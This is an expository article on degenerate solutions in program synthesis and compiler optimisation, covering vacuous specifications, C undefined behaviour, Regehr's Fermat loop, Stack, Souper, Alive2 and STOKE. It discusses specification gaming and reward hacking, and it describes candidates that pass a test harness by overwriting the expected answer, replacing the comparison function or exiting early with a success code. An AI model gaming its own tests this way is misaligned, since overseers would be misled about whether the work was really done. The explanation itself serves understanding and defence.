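# Degenerate solutions in program synthesis: how code search exploits undefined behaviour and other loopholes in specifications

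## How a search for code can satisfy a specification without doing the task

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a set of tests, or an older program whose results the new one has to reproduce. Most current tools search for a program by generating candidates, checking each one against the specification, and keeping one that passes. Excel's FlashFill feature uses this method to fill a spreadsheet column from a few examples, and compiler engineers use it to look for more efficient versions of existing code.

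The search selects programs only by whether they pass the check, so it may return one that passes without doing the task the check's author had in mind. Such a program is called a degenerate solution, and nothing in the result will mark it as a failure. A "sorting" routine that always returns an empty list is about the simplest example. If the check covers only whether the output is in order, the empty list passes because it has no two elements to be out of order.

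### Searching for a program

Early work treated synthesis as theorem proving. A constructive proof that every input has a suitable output contains a method for computing that output. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports that scalable tools of this kind were difficult to build. It surveys an approach in which the user supplies a formula for the desired behaviour and a grammar that limits the expressions the tool may try. The simplest tool tests these expressions in order of length, starting with the shortest.

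Testing a candidate is the hard part, because a function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, far too many to run. Tools therefore use a solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. The formula here describes a counterexample, an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the candidate meets the specification on every input.

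Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between a learner and a solver. The tool keeps a list of inputs, which can start out empty. The learner proposes a candidate that works on every input in the list, and the solver looks for an input on which the candidate fails. The tool adds that input to the list and repeats both steps. Alur and colleagues trace this process for a function that should return the larger of two numbers, x and y.

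Any candidate is acceptable while the list of input pairs is empty, and the learner starts with x. The solver finds that x fails on (0, 1), where the larger number is 1 but the candidate returns 0. The learner switches to y, which fails on (1, 0). The third candidate, the constant 1, is correct on both pairs but fails on (0, 0). The fourth, x + y, is correct on all three pairs collected so far, and only the solver's search over all inputs reveals that it fails on (1, 1), where the sum is 2. The fifth returns y if x ≤ y and x otherwise, and the solver finds no counterexample.

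The loop tends to converge faster than one would expect. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes Sketch, a system in which a programmer writes most of a program and leaves holes for the tool to fill. In one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the tool found more than 1,024 integer constants after only 600 candidates. The proposed explanation is an empirical hypothesis that, for most sketches, a small set of awkward inputs determines the whole solution. The method is still in use, and *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) applies it to recursive programs.

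Other systems score programs instead of checking them with a solver. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a large language model writes variations on the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which is user-supplied code, runs and scores each one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it on 67 mathematics problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and likened the process to natural selection. Programs are selected only by their scores, which don't prove that a program meets the specification on all inputs.

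### The specification as a formula

Behind both kinds of search stands the same statement:

∃p ∀x: Pre(x) → Post(x, p(x))

In words, there is a program p such that, for every input x that satisfies the precondition Pre, x and the output p(x) satisfy the postcondition Post. The precondition is what one may assume about the input, and the postcondition is what must then be true of the output. For sorting, Pre might be that x is a list of at most a thousand integers. In Alur and colleagues' version, Post is that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input and that each number in the output is no larger than the next.

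A small error in such a formula can change the problem being solved. *Theory*, a page of University of Washington course notes, gives an example in which the goal is to find a constant c such that c · x = x + x for every integer x. If the query omits "for every x", the solver only has to find one pair of values for c and x that satisfies the equation. It returns c = 0 and x = 0, which the notes call "a correct answer to the wrong question". With the quantifier restored, the solver returns c = 2.

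The statement "if A then B" (A → B) is false only when A is true and B is false, so programmers often write it as "not A, or B". For example, Solar-Lezama's check on a matrix-transposing routine requires that either the indices i and j lie outside the matrix, or the entry at (i, j) of the input equals the entry at (j, i) of the output. When A is false, the requirement holds whether or not B is true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

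The formula shows how trivial solutions can arise. Pre can be false, or the output p(x) can have no defined value. The check can cover only some inputs instead of every x, or less of the output than Post should. In the formula, Pre and Post are fixed while p runs, but on a real computer p may be able to change them.

### Cheating at sorting

If the check covers only order, a program that returns an empty list passes. So does a program that returns as many zeros as the input had numbers, and this one would also pass a check on length. The clause "exactly the same numbers" rules out both programs, but it is easy to forget because no human programmer would submit a program that returns an empty list.

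Suppose that Post is complete but the check consists of three test lists. A program can pass by comparing its input with those three lists and returning a stored answer for each. At least one real tool starts from a program of this sort. *Program Synthesis From Partial Traces*, by Ferreira, Nicolet and colleagues, presents Syren, which turns logs of a person's actions (traces) into a script. In the paper's example, an administrator stops a cloud machine, checks its status, and forces a stop if it has not yet stopped. The specification is the traces of two such sessions. Syren's starting program has one branch per trace and replays the recorded calls, including the machine names, so it meets the specification by construction but is useless for a third machine.

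Syren starts from this replay program and rewrites it step by step to lower a score, which adds 10 for every statement, 1 for every parameter and 1 for every use of the variable that selects the branch. The score falls from 62 to 41, and the resulting script takes the machine's name as an input. But two traces are too few to produce the right test for when to force the stop. The simplest test that fits both traces is "the machine is i-09dc8". Ferreira and colleagues note that getting the test they want, "the status is not 'stopped'", takes at least one more trace.

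A mathematical condition such as "this function is positive everywhere" is hard to check directly, so an evaluator may check only a discrete set of points. A function can then pass even if it is negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues list this among the weaknesses that let AlphaEvolve find loopholes instead of genuine solutions. Solver-based tools have a milder form of this weakness. Sketch, for example, guarantees its answer only for inputs up to a bound.

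A false precondition does more damage than a thin set of tests. Suppose someone writing a precondition means "length between 1 and 1,000" but swaps the bounds. No list has a length of at least 1,000 and at most 1, so Pre is false for every x and every program passes. A precondition can also start out true and become false. The test harness is the code that runs a candidate and compares its output with the expected one. If the harness checks that "the list has at least two elements" after the candidate has run on the same memory, a candidate that empties the input list passes. Controllers for machines and circuits can make their own assumptions false more often than sorting routines can, because they act on the surroundings that those assumptions describe.

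The test harness and the candidate program often run in the same process, so the candidate can change or bypass the check. A sorting routine could overwrite the stored expected answer with its own unsorted output, replace the comparison function with one that always returns true, or end the process early with the exit code that means success. In each case, p determines the result of Post, which was supposed to be a fixed condition on p.

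A C routine that is supposed to sort n numbers can instead allocate memory for them, write nothing into it, and return it. C does not define what that memory contains. If the check runs the routine, the memory may happen to hold the sorted list that the test harness computed a moment earlier for comparison, and the routine passes. If the check is a logical one that covers only executions with defined behaviour, there is nothing to check, and the routine passes vacuously.

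### Undefined behaviour

The C standard defines undefined behaviour as behaviour, on the use of an erroneous or nonportable construct or of erroneous data, "for which this document imposes no requirements". Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from the C committee's study group on the subject, quotes the definition and explains what follows from it. These are three common cases:

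- Reading an uninitialised variable, as in `int x; return x;`. Nothing has put a value into x.
- Accessing an array out of bounds, as in `int a[5]; a[42] = 0;`. The array has no element 42.
- Overflowing a signed integer, as in `INT_MAX + 1`, where INT_MAX is the largest value of the type. Unsigned integers wrap round to zero by definition, but signed ones have no defined result.

The designers of C left some behaviour undefined so that programs could run faster. Chris Lattner gives examples in *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011). Java sets every new variable to zero, which is wasted work for a large array that the program is about to overwrite. If C defined the result of out-of-bounds accesses, each access would need a range check. And because signed overflow has no defined result, a compiler can simplify `x + 1 > x` to "true".

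John Regehr explains in *A Guide to Undefined Behavior in C and C++, Part 1* (2010) that an operation that can be undefined has a precondition, whether or not anybody wrote it down. For example, a function might return the value of `(a + 1) > a` for an int `a`. If `a` is anything other than `INT_MAX`, the addition has a defined result and the function must return 1. If `a` is `INT_MAX`, any result is acceptable. Code that returns 1 without adding anything is therefore correct in both cases, and a good compiler emits exactly that. If a compiler option makes signed overflow wrap, the function must return 0 when `a` is `INT_MAX`, so the compiler has to emit a real addition and comparison.

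A function's behaviour may be defined for every input, for only some inputs, or for none. Regehr points out that if it is defined for none, the compiler need not even produce a return instruction. The same freedom applies to refinement, the relation in which a new program shows only behaviours that the original was allowed to show, so the new program may do anything on inputs for which the original's behaviour is undefined.

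Accounts differ on how much of a program's execution an undefined operation affects. According to Regehr, one undefined operation makes the whole execution meaningless, including the part before it. Svoboda gives a narrower reading, in which output that the program should print before it reaches the undefined operation must still appear. A note in the latest standard supports this reading.

None of this has to be visible when the program runs, because by then the C code has been compiled to machine code, which has its own rules. Galois' *Undefined behavior*, documentation for a tool that analyses compiled programs, gives two examples. Processors generally don't distinguish between signed and unsigned integers, and their addition has a defined result for all inputs. When a C program writes past the end of an array into a neighbouring variable, the compiled program performs a few more ordinary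 writes, because the boundary between the two variables no longer exists.

Testing a compiled program can therefore give consistent and even correct results from an operation that C leaves undefined. Those results hold for the compiler, settings and memory layout used in the test. Regehr describes how the GCC compiler handled overflow one way for many years until an improvement to the optimiser changed the behaviour without warning. Such faults often stay hidden at the low optimisation levels that programmers use during development, as Svoboda notes, so many tests can miss them.

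### Programs that never halt

An endless loop also leaves p(x) without a value, and the two standard notions of correctness in program proofs differ on this case. A program is partially correct if, whenever it halts on an input that meets Pre, its output meets Post. It is totally correct if it also halts on every such input. A program that always loops forever is therefore partially correct for any specification, including one for sorting.

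The usual method for verifying loops proves only partial correctness, meaning that the result is right if the loop ends. In a small example from Alur and colleagues, j should equal m + n when a loop ends, given that m is not negative. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds when the loop begins, stays true after each pass, and implies the result on exit. A loop that never exits can meet these requirements. Proving that the loop exits takes a separate argument, typically that some quantity falls with each pass and cannot fall forever. Tests with a time limit are safer here, since a harness can count a missing answer as a failure.

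### Overfitting, bugs and surprises

Degenerate solutions are easy to confuse with overfitted ones, which fit the examples collected so far but violate the specification, as x + y did in the search for the larger of two numbers. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) found in *Overfitting in Synthesis* that richer grammars produce more overfitted candidates. On one benchmark, the same tool needed 19 rounds of the loop with a grammar of simple comparisons and 88 with full integer arithmetic. The solver eventually rejects overfitted candidates, but it never rejects a degenerate solution, because a degenerate solution satisfies the specification.

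When the examples are the whole specification, whether a program is degenerate or overfitted depends on which examples there are. Syren's test for the machine i-09dc8 is degenerate if there are only two traces, but a suitable third trace would make it an overfitted candidate that the check rejects.

An ordinary bug is an error that nothing selected for. Regehr describes one in Native Client, Google's sandbox for untrusted code. A routine code cleanup introduced a shift of a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and on x86 processors the sandboxing step became code that did nothing. The change had four listed reviewers, two of whom explicitly approved it. Like a degenerate solution, this bug involved undefined behaviour and an incomplete check, but the programmers would probably not have made the same mistake if they had redone the cleanup. A degenerate solution tends to recur in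 repeated searches because the check selects for it.

A program's strangeness alone is not evidence that it is degenerate. Given a rough template, Sketch found that `~x & (x + 1)` isolates the lowest 0 in a binary word, and then that adding 0xFFFFFFFF in the same template finds the lowest 1. Few people would think of the second trick unaided. Both solutions do the whole task, which was to match a simple, slow reference program on every 32-bit word.

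Other cases are hard to classify. Suppose every test list for a sorting task contains only numbers from 0 to 255, and the search returns a routine that keeps 256 counters, counts how often each number occurs, and writes the numbers out in order. This is an excellent way to sort bytes, and on long lists it is faster than any method that compares elements. Given the number 300, however, it writes outside its array of counters. The solution is clever and legitimate if the author had only bytes in mind and forgot to say so in Pre, but degenerate if the small numbers were an accident of the tests. The program, the check and the test results are the same in both cases, so only the author's intention distinguishes them, and the author may never have thought about numbers above 255.

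### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude that artificial agents' bad and good surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. They define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a training reward or a score, this is commonly called reward hacking. Their main example is a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. At the good end of the spectrum they put Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and was pivotal in its game.

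Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse by finding an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. They also highlight the assumption that an agent's actions cannot affect its own specification, which holds in a sealed simulator but not in the real world. A sorting routine that overwrites the expected answer, for example, violates this assumption.

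"Gaming" and "cheating" imply intent, but selection alone can produce the behaviour. The tool described earlier tries programs from the shortest upwards and stops at the first that passes. If the check tests only whether the output is in order, "return the empty list" passes and is shorter than any sorting algorithm, so the tool finds it first. It does this without any concept of sorting. The same preference for short programs led Syren away from its replay program, so whether the preference helps depends on which programs the check accepts.

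Evolutionary search also produces this result. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to look for a measure of progress in a procedure that simplifies singular geometric shapes. In the first few runs, some evolved functions relied on signals such as the number of certain objects the procedure had created so far, which goes up as the procedure runs, whether or not the shape is getting simpler. Because a language model writes the variations, it is harder to say what the generator represents about the task. The selection step still keeps functions that score well, even if they track how long the procedure has run.

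## Compilers and the Souper superoptimiser: when the original program is undefined

A compiler also works to a specification, which is the program it translates. It may emit any machine code whose visible behaviour the language allows for that program. Ordinary optimisers use this freedom by applying hand-written rules, while a superoptimiser searches for the most efficient code that can replace a given piece of code. For both, if the program has no defined behaviour, every translation meets the specification.

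### The Fermat experiment

In 2010 Regehr wanted an infinite loop that compilers would not recognise as infinite. He wrote a search for whole numbers a, b and c between 1 and 1,000 such that a³ = b³ + c³. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any such numbers, and the proof for cubes dates from 1770. In outline, the function that does the search looks like this:

```
while (1) {
  if (a*a*a == b*b*b + c*c*c) return 1;
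  /* go to the next a, b, c; after the last, start again */
}
return 0;
```

The main program prints that the theorem "has been disproved" if the function returns 1, and that it has not if the function returns 0. It should run forever and print neither. When Regehr compiled it with Intel's compiler, Sun's compiler, Open64 and Clang 2.7, each version stopped and printed that the theorem had been disproved.

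No compiler did any number theory. The result follows from four steps:

1. The loop has no side effects. It prints nothing, writes to no file, and changes only three local variables that nothing else reads.
2. The compiler assumes that a loop without side effects ends sooner or later.
3. `while (1)` has no exit condition, so execution can never reach `return 0`. (Sun's compiler printed a warning about this.) The only way out of the function is `return 1`.
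4. The function therefore returns 1 if it returns at all. The compiler can delete the loop and return 1 immediately.

In an earlier version the function returned nothing, and several compilers reduced it to a single return instruction. Regehr then added a line at the end that printed the values of a, b and c. With that line in place, the compilers emitted the real search, which never finishes. A compiler can emit code that reports a counterexample without searching for one, but code that prints the counterexample's values has to find them first.

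Several readers suspected integer overflow, which is undefined in C and would have excused the compilers. The bound of 1,000 excludes it. Each cube is at most 1,000,000,000, so the sum of two is at most 2,000,000,000, and a signed 32-bit integer can hold 2,147,483,647. The counters go back to 1 as soon as they pass 1,000, before the program cubes them. (The bound could have been as high as 1,023.)

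### What the standards allowed

That leaves step 2, the assumption that the loop ends. Regehr's *Compilers and Termination Revisited* traces the dispute over C to one clause about files. When a program terminates, its files must contain what they would contain if the standard's idealised machine had run it. If "terminates" refers to the idealised machine, the clause never applies, because that machine never finishes the Fermat search. If it refers to the compiled program, the compilers broke the rule, because their program finished after printing a sentence that the idealised machine never prints. Regehr held the second view, and the compiler vendors apparently held the first. He concluded that the standard was flawed.

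The draft of the next C++ standard said that a loop that does no input or output, touches no volatile variable (one whose every access counts as visible) and performs no synchronisation "may be assumed by the implementation to terminate". A program that violates this assumption has undefined behaviour, so a C++ compiler may turn a search for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem into a program that reports the theorem false. The committee wanted to let compilers delete empty loops and move code across other loops without having to prove that the loops end, which is impossible in general. Java's designers made the opposite choice, so a Java version of the search must run forever.

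C11 adopted the C++ assumption but exempted loops whose condition is a constant. The function above loops on the constant 1, so a C11 compiler must let it run forever. Regehr's earlier version used the comparison of cubes as its loop condition, so a C11 compiler may still delete that loop. Most programmers would regard the two forms as the same loop. WG21's *Trivial infinite loops are not Undefined Behavior*, a proposal to the C++ standards committee, calls the difference surprising.

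The proposal is the basis of a change in C++26. In its opening example, the main function consists of `while (true);`, and below it is a function that prints "Hello world!" but is never called. Recent versions of Clang turned this into a program that prints the greeting. The compiler deletes the loop and everything that should come after it, so the processor continues into whatever code comes next in memory. Under the new rule, a loop with an empty body and a condition that is always true loops forever. According to CWG, the committee's core working group, the change was adopted in March 2024.

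The exemption is deliberately narrow. A loop with a `break` or even a meaningless statement in its body doesn't qualify, so the Fermat function is still undefined in C++26. A study group on concurrency had voted on copying C's wider exemption, with five in favour, eight against and five neutral. The proposal's objection is that C's rule would slow down ordinary loops, especially on graphics processors. At the usual optimisation level for C++11 and later, GCC still assumes that a loop with an exit will eventually take it, according to the documentation that Jelinek (2024) quotes in the patch implementing the change.

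Infinite loops have real uses, mostly in software that runs without an operating system. After a fatal error, version 2.6.0 of the Linux kernel halted the machine with an empty endless loop. One group compiling embedded software with LLVM, the open-source compiler framework that includes Clang, found that the compiler had removed such a loop, causing the processor to execute random code. LLVM's developers considered this a bug and fixed it within days of Regehr's post.

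### Stack: finding the code that optimisers may delete

The same kind of deduction can lead a compiler to delete code that programmers rely on for security. A function in the Linux kernel read a field through a pointer called `tun` and, on the next line, returned an error if `tun` was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so GCC concluded from the read that `tun` could not be null and deleted the check. This turned a minor bug into a vulnerability that an attacker could use to gain control of the system.

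Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, call such code unstable and describe Stack, a tool that finds it. Stack compares what an optimiser can remove with and without the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. For a fragment of code e, let R(x) mean that execution reaches e on input x. Let Δ(x) mean that nothing the program executes on input x is undefined. Stack puts two questions to a solver:

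- Is there an x for which R(x) holds?
- Is there an x for which R(x) and Δ(x) both hold?

If no input reaches e, e is ordinary dead code and Stack removes it silently. If some input reaches e but every such input triggers undefined behaviour, only an optimiser that relies on the assumption can delete e, and Stack reports it. In the kernel example, execution reaches the error return only if `tun` is null, but Δ requires `tun` to be non-null because of the earlier read, so no value of `tun` satisfies both conditions.

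Stack treats expressions similarly, by trying to replace a condition with "true" or "false". For a signed integer x, the test `x + 100 < x` is commonly used to try to detect overflow. It is true for some x if integers wrap round, but never true if overflow cannot happen. Wang and colleagues tried six such checks on 12 compilers and found that a GCC version from 2001 deleted only this one, while the 2013 version deleted five. Two commercial compilers removed some checks even at their lowest optimisation level, so turning optimisation down does not reliably protect them.

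Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues ran Stack on a range of systems software and reported what it found. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs, including 32 in the Linux kernel. Stack also found unstable code in 3,471 (40%) of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contained C or C++.

The Debian figure counts packages at risk, many of which may have worked correctly. Stack produced 68 reports for the database Postgres. Nine were bugs that the developers promptly fixed once shown that they could crash the server. In another 29, Intel's or PathScale's compiler discarded the code. A further 26 were what Wang and colleagues call time bombs, checks that no compiler in their survey removed but that a future one might. The remaining four were redundant checks. Stack also misses some cases because it examines one function at a time to limit the computation.

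### How much speed the assumption buys

The usual justification for these deletions is speed. A standard example is a loop that steps through an array with a 32-bit counter on a 64-bit machine. Because signed overflow is undefined, the compiler can use a 64-bit counter instead and skip a conversion on every pass. Popescu and Lopes (2025) report in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* that this makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

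Gains in whole programs are much smaller. Popescu and Lopes modified LLVM so that they could switch off 18 ways of exploiting undefined behaviour, separately or together. They ran 129 performance tests from 24 programs on Intel, AMD and ARM machines and treated differences of up to 2% as noise. Turning off the exploitation slowed programs minimally on average. On the ARM machine, it made them faster on average when the compiler also optimised across source files at link time.

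Some individual tests slowed down. The largest loss among the 12 cases that Popescu and Lopes analysed in detail was 13%, in the JSON parser simdjson, and link-time optimisation recovered it. Only two of the 12 were losses that no standard compiler technique could recover, of 4% and 3%. Two others were improvements, including a 7% gain from a loop landing at a better address in memory. The assumption behind the Fermat result, that loops without side effects end, was one of the 18 switches but caused none of the 12 cases.

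Popescu and Lopes acknowledge that they may have missed some of the ways LLVM exploits undefined behaviour, and that 24 programs cannot represent every field. A signal-processing routine that spends all its time in one loop could lose much more speed than the average program. Still, the study is the best available measurement for typical C and C++ software, and it doesn't support the belief that these optimisations are essential.

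### How Souper searches

Compiler engineers write each optimisation by hand, which limits how many loopholes a compiler exploits. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, which finds optimisations for LLVM by program synthesis. Souper works on LLVM's intermediate representation, a simple language between source code and machine code. C, C++, Rust and Swift programs pass through it.

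For each instruction that produces an integer, Souper traces back through the calculations that lead to it and builds a small graph of instructions, called the left-hand side. It then looks for a more efficient right-hand side that computes the same value. It first tries a constant or one of the inputs, which need no new instruction, then a single new instruction, and so on. At each size it runs the counterexample-guided loop of learner and solver.

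A left-hand side can include path conditions, which are facts that must be true because of the branches the program took to get there. Suppose r is true when a equals x and a differs from y, which normally takes two comparisons to check. If the program got there through a branch taken only when x is less than y, a value equal to x can't also equal y, so Souper drops the second comparison and r becomes "a equals x". Where several branches meet again, Souper has a related construct that records what was true on each incoming branch.

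Souper treats path conditions as preconditions, and its verifier looks for a permitted input on which the two sides of a rewrite differ. Contradictory path conditions permit no inputs, so any rewrite would pass vacuously. The synthesiser seems to be safer. Sasnauskas and colleagues gave it the equation y² = x³ + 7 as a path condition and asked for y. The equation has no solution in natural numbers, so any constant would have been vacuously correct, but Souper returned nothing. A likely reason is that the synthesis loop begins with a candidate that works on at least one actual input, and here there was none.

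The intermediate representation has three kinds of undefined behaviour, and Souper handles each differently:

- **Immediate undefined behaviour** comes from operations such as dividing by zero or writing outside an array, and makes the execution meaningless at once. Division by zero is the only case Souper models. It simply tells the solver that the divisor is never zero, whereas some proof tools define the quotient as 0.
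- **Poison** is the result of an operation such as a signed addition that overflows when its instruction carries the "no signed wrap" flag. It spreads through any arithmetic that uses it and does immediate harm only if it reaches an operation such as a branch. Souper follows this spread, including the exception for a choice between two values, where poison in the value not chosen has no effect.
- **Undef** stands for an unspecified value, typically from memory that the program never initialised, and it can be different each time the program reads it. Souper does not model undef and replaces it with zero, which is one of the values it could have had.

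When the original program can produce poison or divide by zero, the solver compares it with the replacement only on inputs for which the original is defined. The replacement may compute anything on all other inputs, and the search for the most efficient code will exploit that freedom.

### "Undefined programs implode"

Regehr, who later worked on Souper, had anticipated this. In a half-serious 2012 post, *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior*, he imagined adding the line `-1<<1;` to the start of any C program. Shifting a negative number left was undefined in the versions of C then current, so no execution of the program would have a defined meaning, and a compiler could report success and emit no code. Most programs in SPEC CINT 2006, a standard set of benchmarks, executed some undefined operation in a normal run, so a legal compiler could make them almost infinitely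 fast. Regehr joked that the benchmark's own check had a bug because it would reject the results.

Regehr returned to the idea in 2014, in a proposal for an LLVM superoptimiser. Under the heading "Undefined programs implode", he predicted that a tool that took undefined behaviour into account would wreck such programs in more or less the way he had described. He suggested, for example, that if a program is about to use a number w as an index into an array of ten elements, the superoptimiser can assume w is between 0 and 9, because any other value leads to undefined behaviour. It can then replace the code that computes w with any more efficient code that gives the same result whenever w is in that range.

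Regehr had mixed feelings about this. He wrote that it might be a reasonable trade if UBSan had a check for every kind of undefined behaviour that the tool exploits. UBSan, Clang's undefined behaviour sanitizer, adds checks to a program and reports violations while it runs, so programmers could find the problem before the optimiser exploited it. In the comments he noted that UBSan still missed some kinds, such as accessing memory through a pointer of the wrong type.

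Several of the SPEC benchmarks misbehaved unless Sasnauskas and colleagues stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behaviour. They also used Souper to compile LLVM and Clang. When Souper could replace values only with constants, the Clang binary shrank from 67.2 to 64.3 megabytes but ran about 2% slower, for reasons they could not explain. When they ran the test suite on an optimised build, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed. In every failure they inspected, LLVM or Clang had executed undefined behaviour.

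Sasnauskas and colleagues believed that the undefined behaviour caused the failures, but said they lacked strong evidence and could not rule out a defect in Souper. All the optimisations that triggered failures used the construct for merging branches, which would fit either explanation. Turning off the exploitation of undefined behaviour did not prevent the failures in LLVM's tests, which they suspected were caused by reads of uninitialised storage.

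Some of LLVM's own optimisations turned defined programs into undefined ones, in ways that were too subtle for the rest of the compiler to exploit but that Souper did exploit. Sasnauskas and colleagues compare Souper to a "hostile" version of Stack that breaks programs instead of printing a diagnosis.

By their account, Souper meets Regehr's condition because UBSan can detect every undefined behaviour that Souper exploits. However, UBSan reports an overflow only when one happens during a run, so this protection depends on the test inputs. Souper's solver reasons about all inputs at once and can exploit an overflow that no test has triggered.

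### Refinement

The rule that permits all this is refinement, which limits new code to behaviours that the language allowed for the old code. Write B(p, x) for the set of behaviours that the language allows for a program p on input x. Then new code refines old code if

∀x: B(new, x) ⊆ B(old, x)

If both are fully defined, each set has one member and refinement is the same as equality. If the old code is undefined on x, B(old, x) contains every possible behaviour, so the condition always holds for x.

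Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, give a version that a solver can check. Leaving aside preconditions, it reads:

∀I, O: (∃N: new(I, N) = O) → (∃M: old(I, M) ⊒ O)

Here I is the input, O is an output, and N and M are the arbitrary choices each program makes, such as the values undef takes. The sign ⊒ means that the right side is equal to the left or more defined. Any value is more defined than poison, and a particular number is more defined than undef. So for every output the new code can produce, the old code must be able to produce the same output or a less defined one.

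Unlike equality, refinement has a direction. If x in the earlier example, `x + 1 > x`, is an 8-bit signed integer and the addition carries the no-overflow flag, the result is true for every x up to 126. At x = 127 the addition overflows and the result is poison, which any value refines, so an optimiser may replace the whole expression with "true". The reverse replacement is wrong because it would introduce poison at x = 127, where the original code returned true.

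The second example is about undef. Shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it, as does adding it to itself, so `x << 1` and `x + x` agree for every ordinary x. If x is undef, the shift reads it once, so the result is always even. The addition reads it twice and may get two different values, say 1 and 2, which add up to 3. An optimiser may therefore replace the addition with the shift, but not the reverse.

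| Old code | New code | Deciding input | Old code may give | New code may give | Refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x + 1 > x`, no overflow | true | x = 127 | poison | true | yes |
| true | `x + 1 > x`, no overflow | x = 127 | true | poison | no |
| `x + x` | `x << 1` | x is undef | any number | any even number | yes |
| `x << 1` | `x + x` | x is undef | any even number | any number | no |

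LLVM's `freeze` instruction turns undef or poison into one arbitrary number that stays the same from then on. An optimiser can therefore replace `x << 1` with an addition if it freezes `x` first and adds the frozen value to itself.

### What Alive2 checks

Alive2 applies the refinement test to LLVM. It takes a function before and after an optimisation, translates both versions into logic, and uses a solver to look for an input on which the new version can behave in a way that the old one could not. It needs no changes to the compiler and no help from the programmer.

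The tool splits the question into smaller checks. It first checks whether any precondition is always false, since a function with an impossible precondition would pass every other check vacuously. The other checks include whether the new code has immediate undefined behaviour only where the old code had it, whether it returns poison only where the old code did, and whether both return the same number when the old result is fully defined. A candidate that is undefined where the original was defined fails, whereas STOKE, a superoptimiser that searches at random, gives such a candidate a worse score.

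Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, about 36,000 of which exercise optimisations of the intermediate representation. These tests almost always pass, because they compare the compiler's output with the text a developer expected. Alive2 found 121 violations of refinement. Of these, 43 were optimisations that go wrong when a value is undef, 18 introduced a branch on undef or poison, and 15 were false alarms or tests designed to fail. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, and by publication they and LLVM's developers had fixed 28.

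One widespread error involved an LLVM instruction that chooses between two values. The compiler used to replace "if x then y, else false" with "x and y", which is equivalent for ordinary truth values. But if x is false and y is poison, the original returns false because it ignores y, while the replacement returns poison. This error accounted for most of the 84 violations that Alive2 found when Lopes and colleagues compiled five applications, including the database SQLite.

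Across the five applications, the optimiser changed about 24,000 functions or versions of functions, and Alive2 proved fewer than a quarter of the changes correct. More than half used features it did not support, and it ran out of time on most of the rest. Alive2 also unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of passes. Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 known LLVM bugs reported by others, and it caught 29. One of the seven it missed involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 cannot handle.

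Better coverage would not have caught the cases earlier in this section. LLVM can mark a loop as one that must either end or keep doing something visible, and a marked loop that does neither has undefined behaviour. If the loop in the Fermat search is marked this way, deleting the search is a valid refinement. Deleting the null check in the kernel was also valid, as were the overflow-based optimisations with which Souper broke SPEC benchmarks. Alive2 compares the new program with the old one, so it can show that the optimiser added no errors, but it gives no protection if the old program was already undefined.

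### A contract that programmers cannot see

Compiler developers defend these optimisations by saying that the compiler follows the language definition. The definition lists what a program must not do, and a program that does any of those things is broken however it is compiled. They add that a compiler can't distinguish wanted deductions from unwanted ones. The reasoning that removed the kernel's null check also removes thousands of redundant checks. Wang and colleagues accept both points, and the defence is right that the mistake is the programmer's.

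Whether the contract is reasonable is a separate question. C99 has around 191 kinds of undefined behaviour by Regehr's count, and most of them cannot be seen in the program's text. *Don't Look UB* (Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2023) points out that a compiler need not warn about them either. A violation can therefore stay hidden until a compiler upgrade breaks the program.

Experts do no better at following the rules. In 2012 Regehr reported that both GCC and Clang executed undefined operations even while compiling an empty program. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings for the combination of poison and LLVM's choice instruction, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. It is hard to blame application programmers for not knowing rules that optimiser writers disagree about. The performance study weakens the defence further, because it suggests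 that most programs gain very little for the risk. The complaint seems stronger for general software, and the defence is strongest for the few loops where the speed gain is real.

A Postgres bug shows that even careful programmers can miss the contract. The smallest 64-bit integer is −2^63, and dividing it by −1 gives 2^63, which does not fit in 64 bits as a signed integer. The developers knew about this case, and their code divided first and then checked whether the result had wrapped round. But the division is undefined in C, and on 64-bit x86 processors it stops the program, so anyone who could submit a query could crash the server. Wang and colleagues proposed comparing the two numbers with −2^63 and −1 before dividing. The developers chose instead to negate the first number and check its sign. Negating −2^63 also overflows, and Stack flagged the new test as well.

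The developers had tried that division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues think the developers ran it on a 32-bit processor, where the compiler calls a library routine that happens to return −2^63. A run-time check of the kind Regehr asked for examines the operands before the division, so it would have reported the error on either processor.

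## STOKE: penalising undefined behaviour inside a random search

Souper uses undefined behaviour in the original program to justify changing it, whereas STOKE mostly has to deal with undefined behaviour in its own candidates. It generates them by editing machine code at random, so many of them crash, divide by zero or read uninitialised registers. STOKE adds a penalty to a candidate's score for each such fault instead of discarding the candidate (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, *Stochastic Superoptimization*, 2013).

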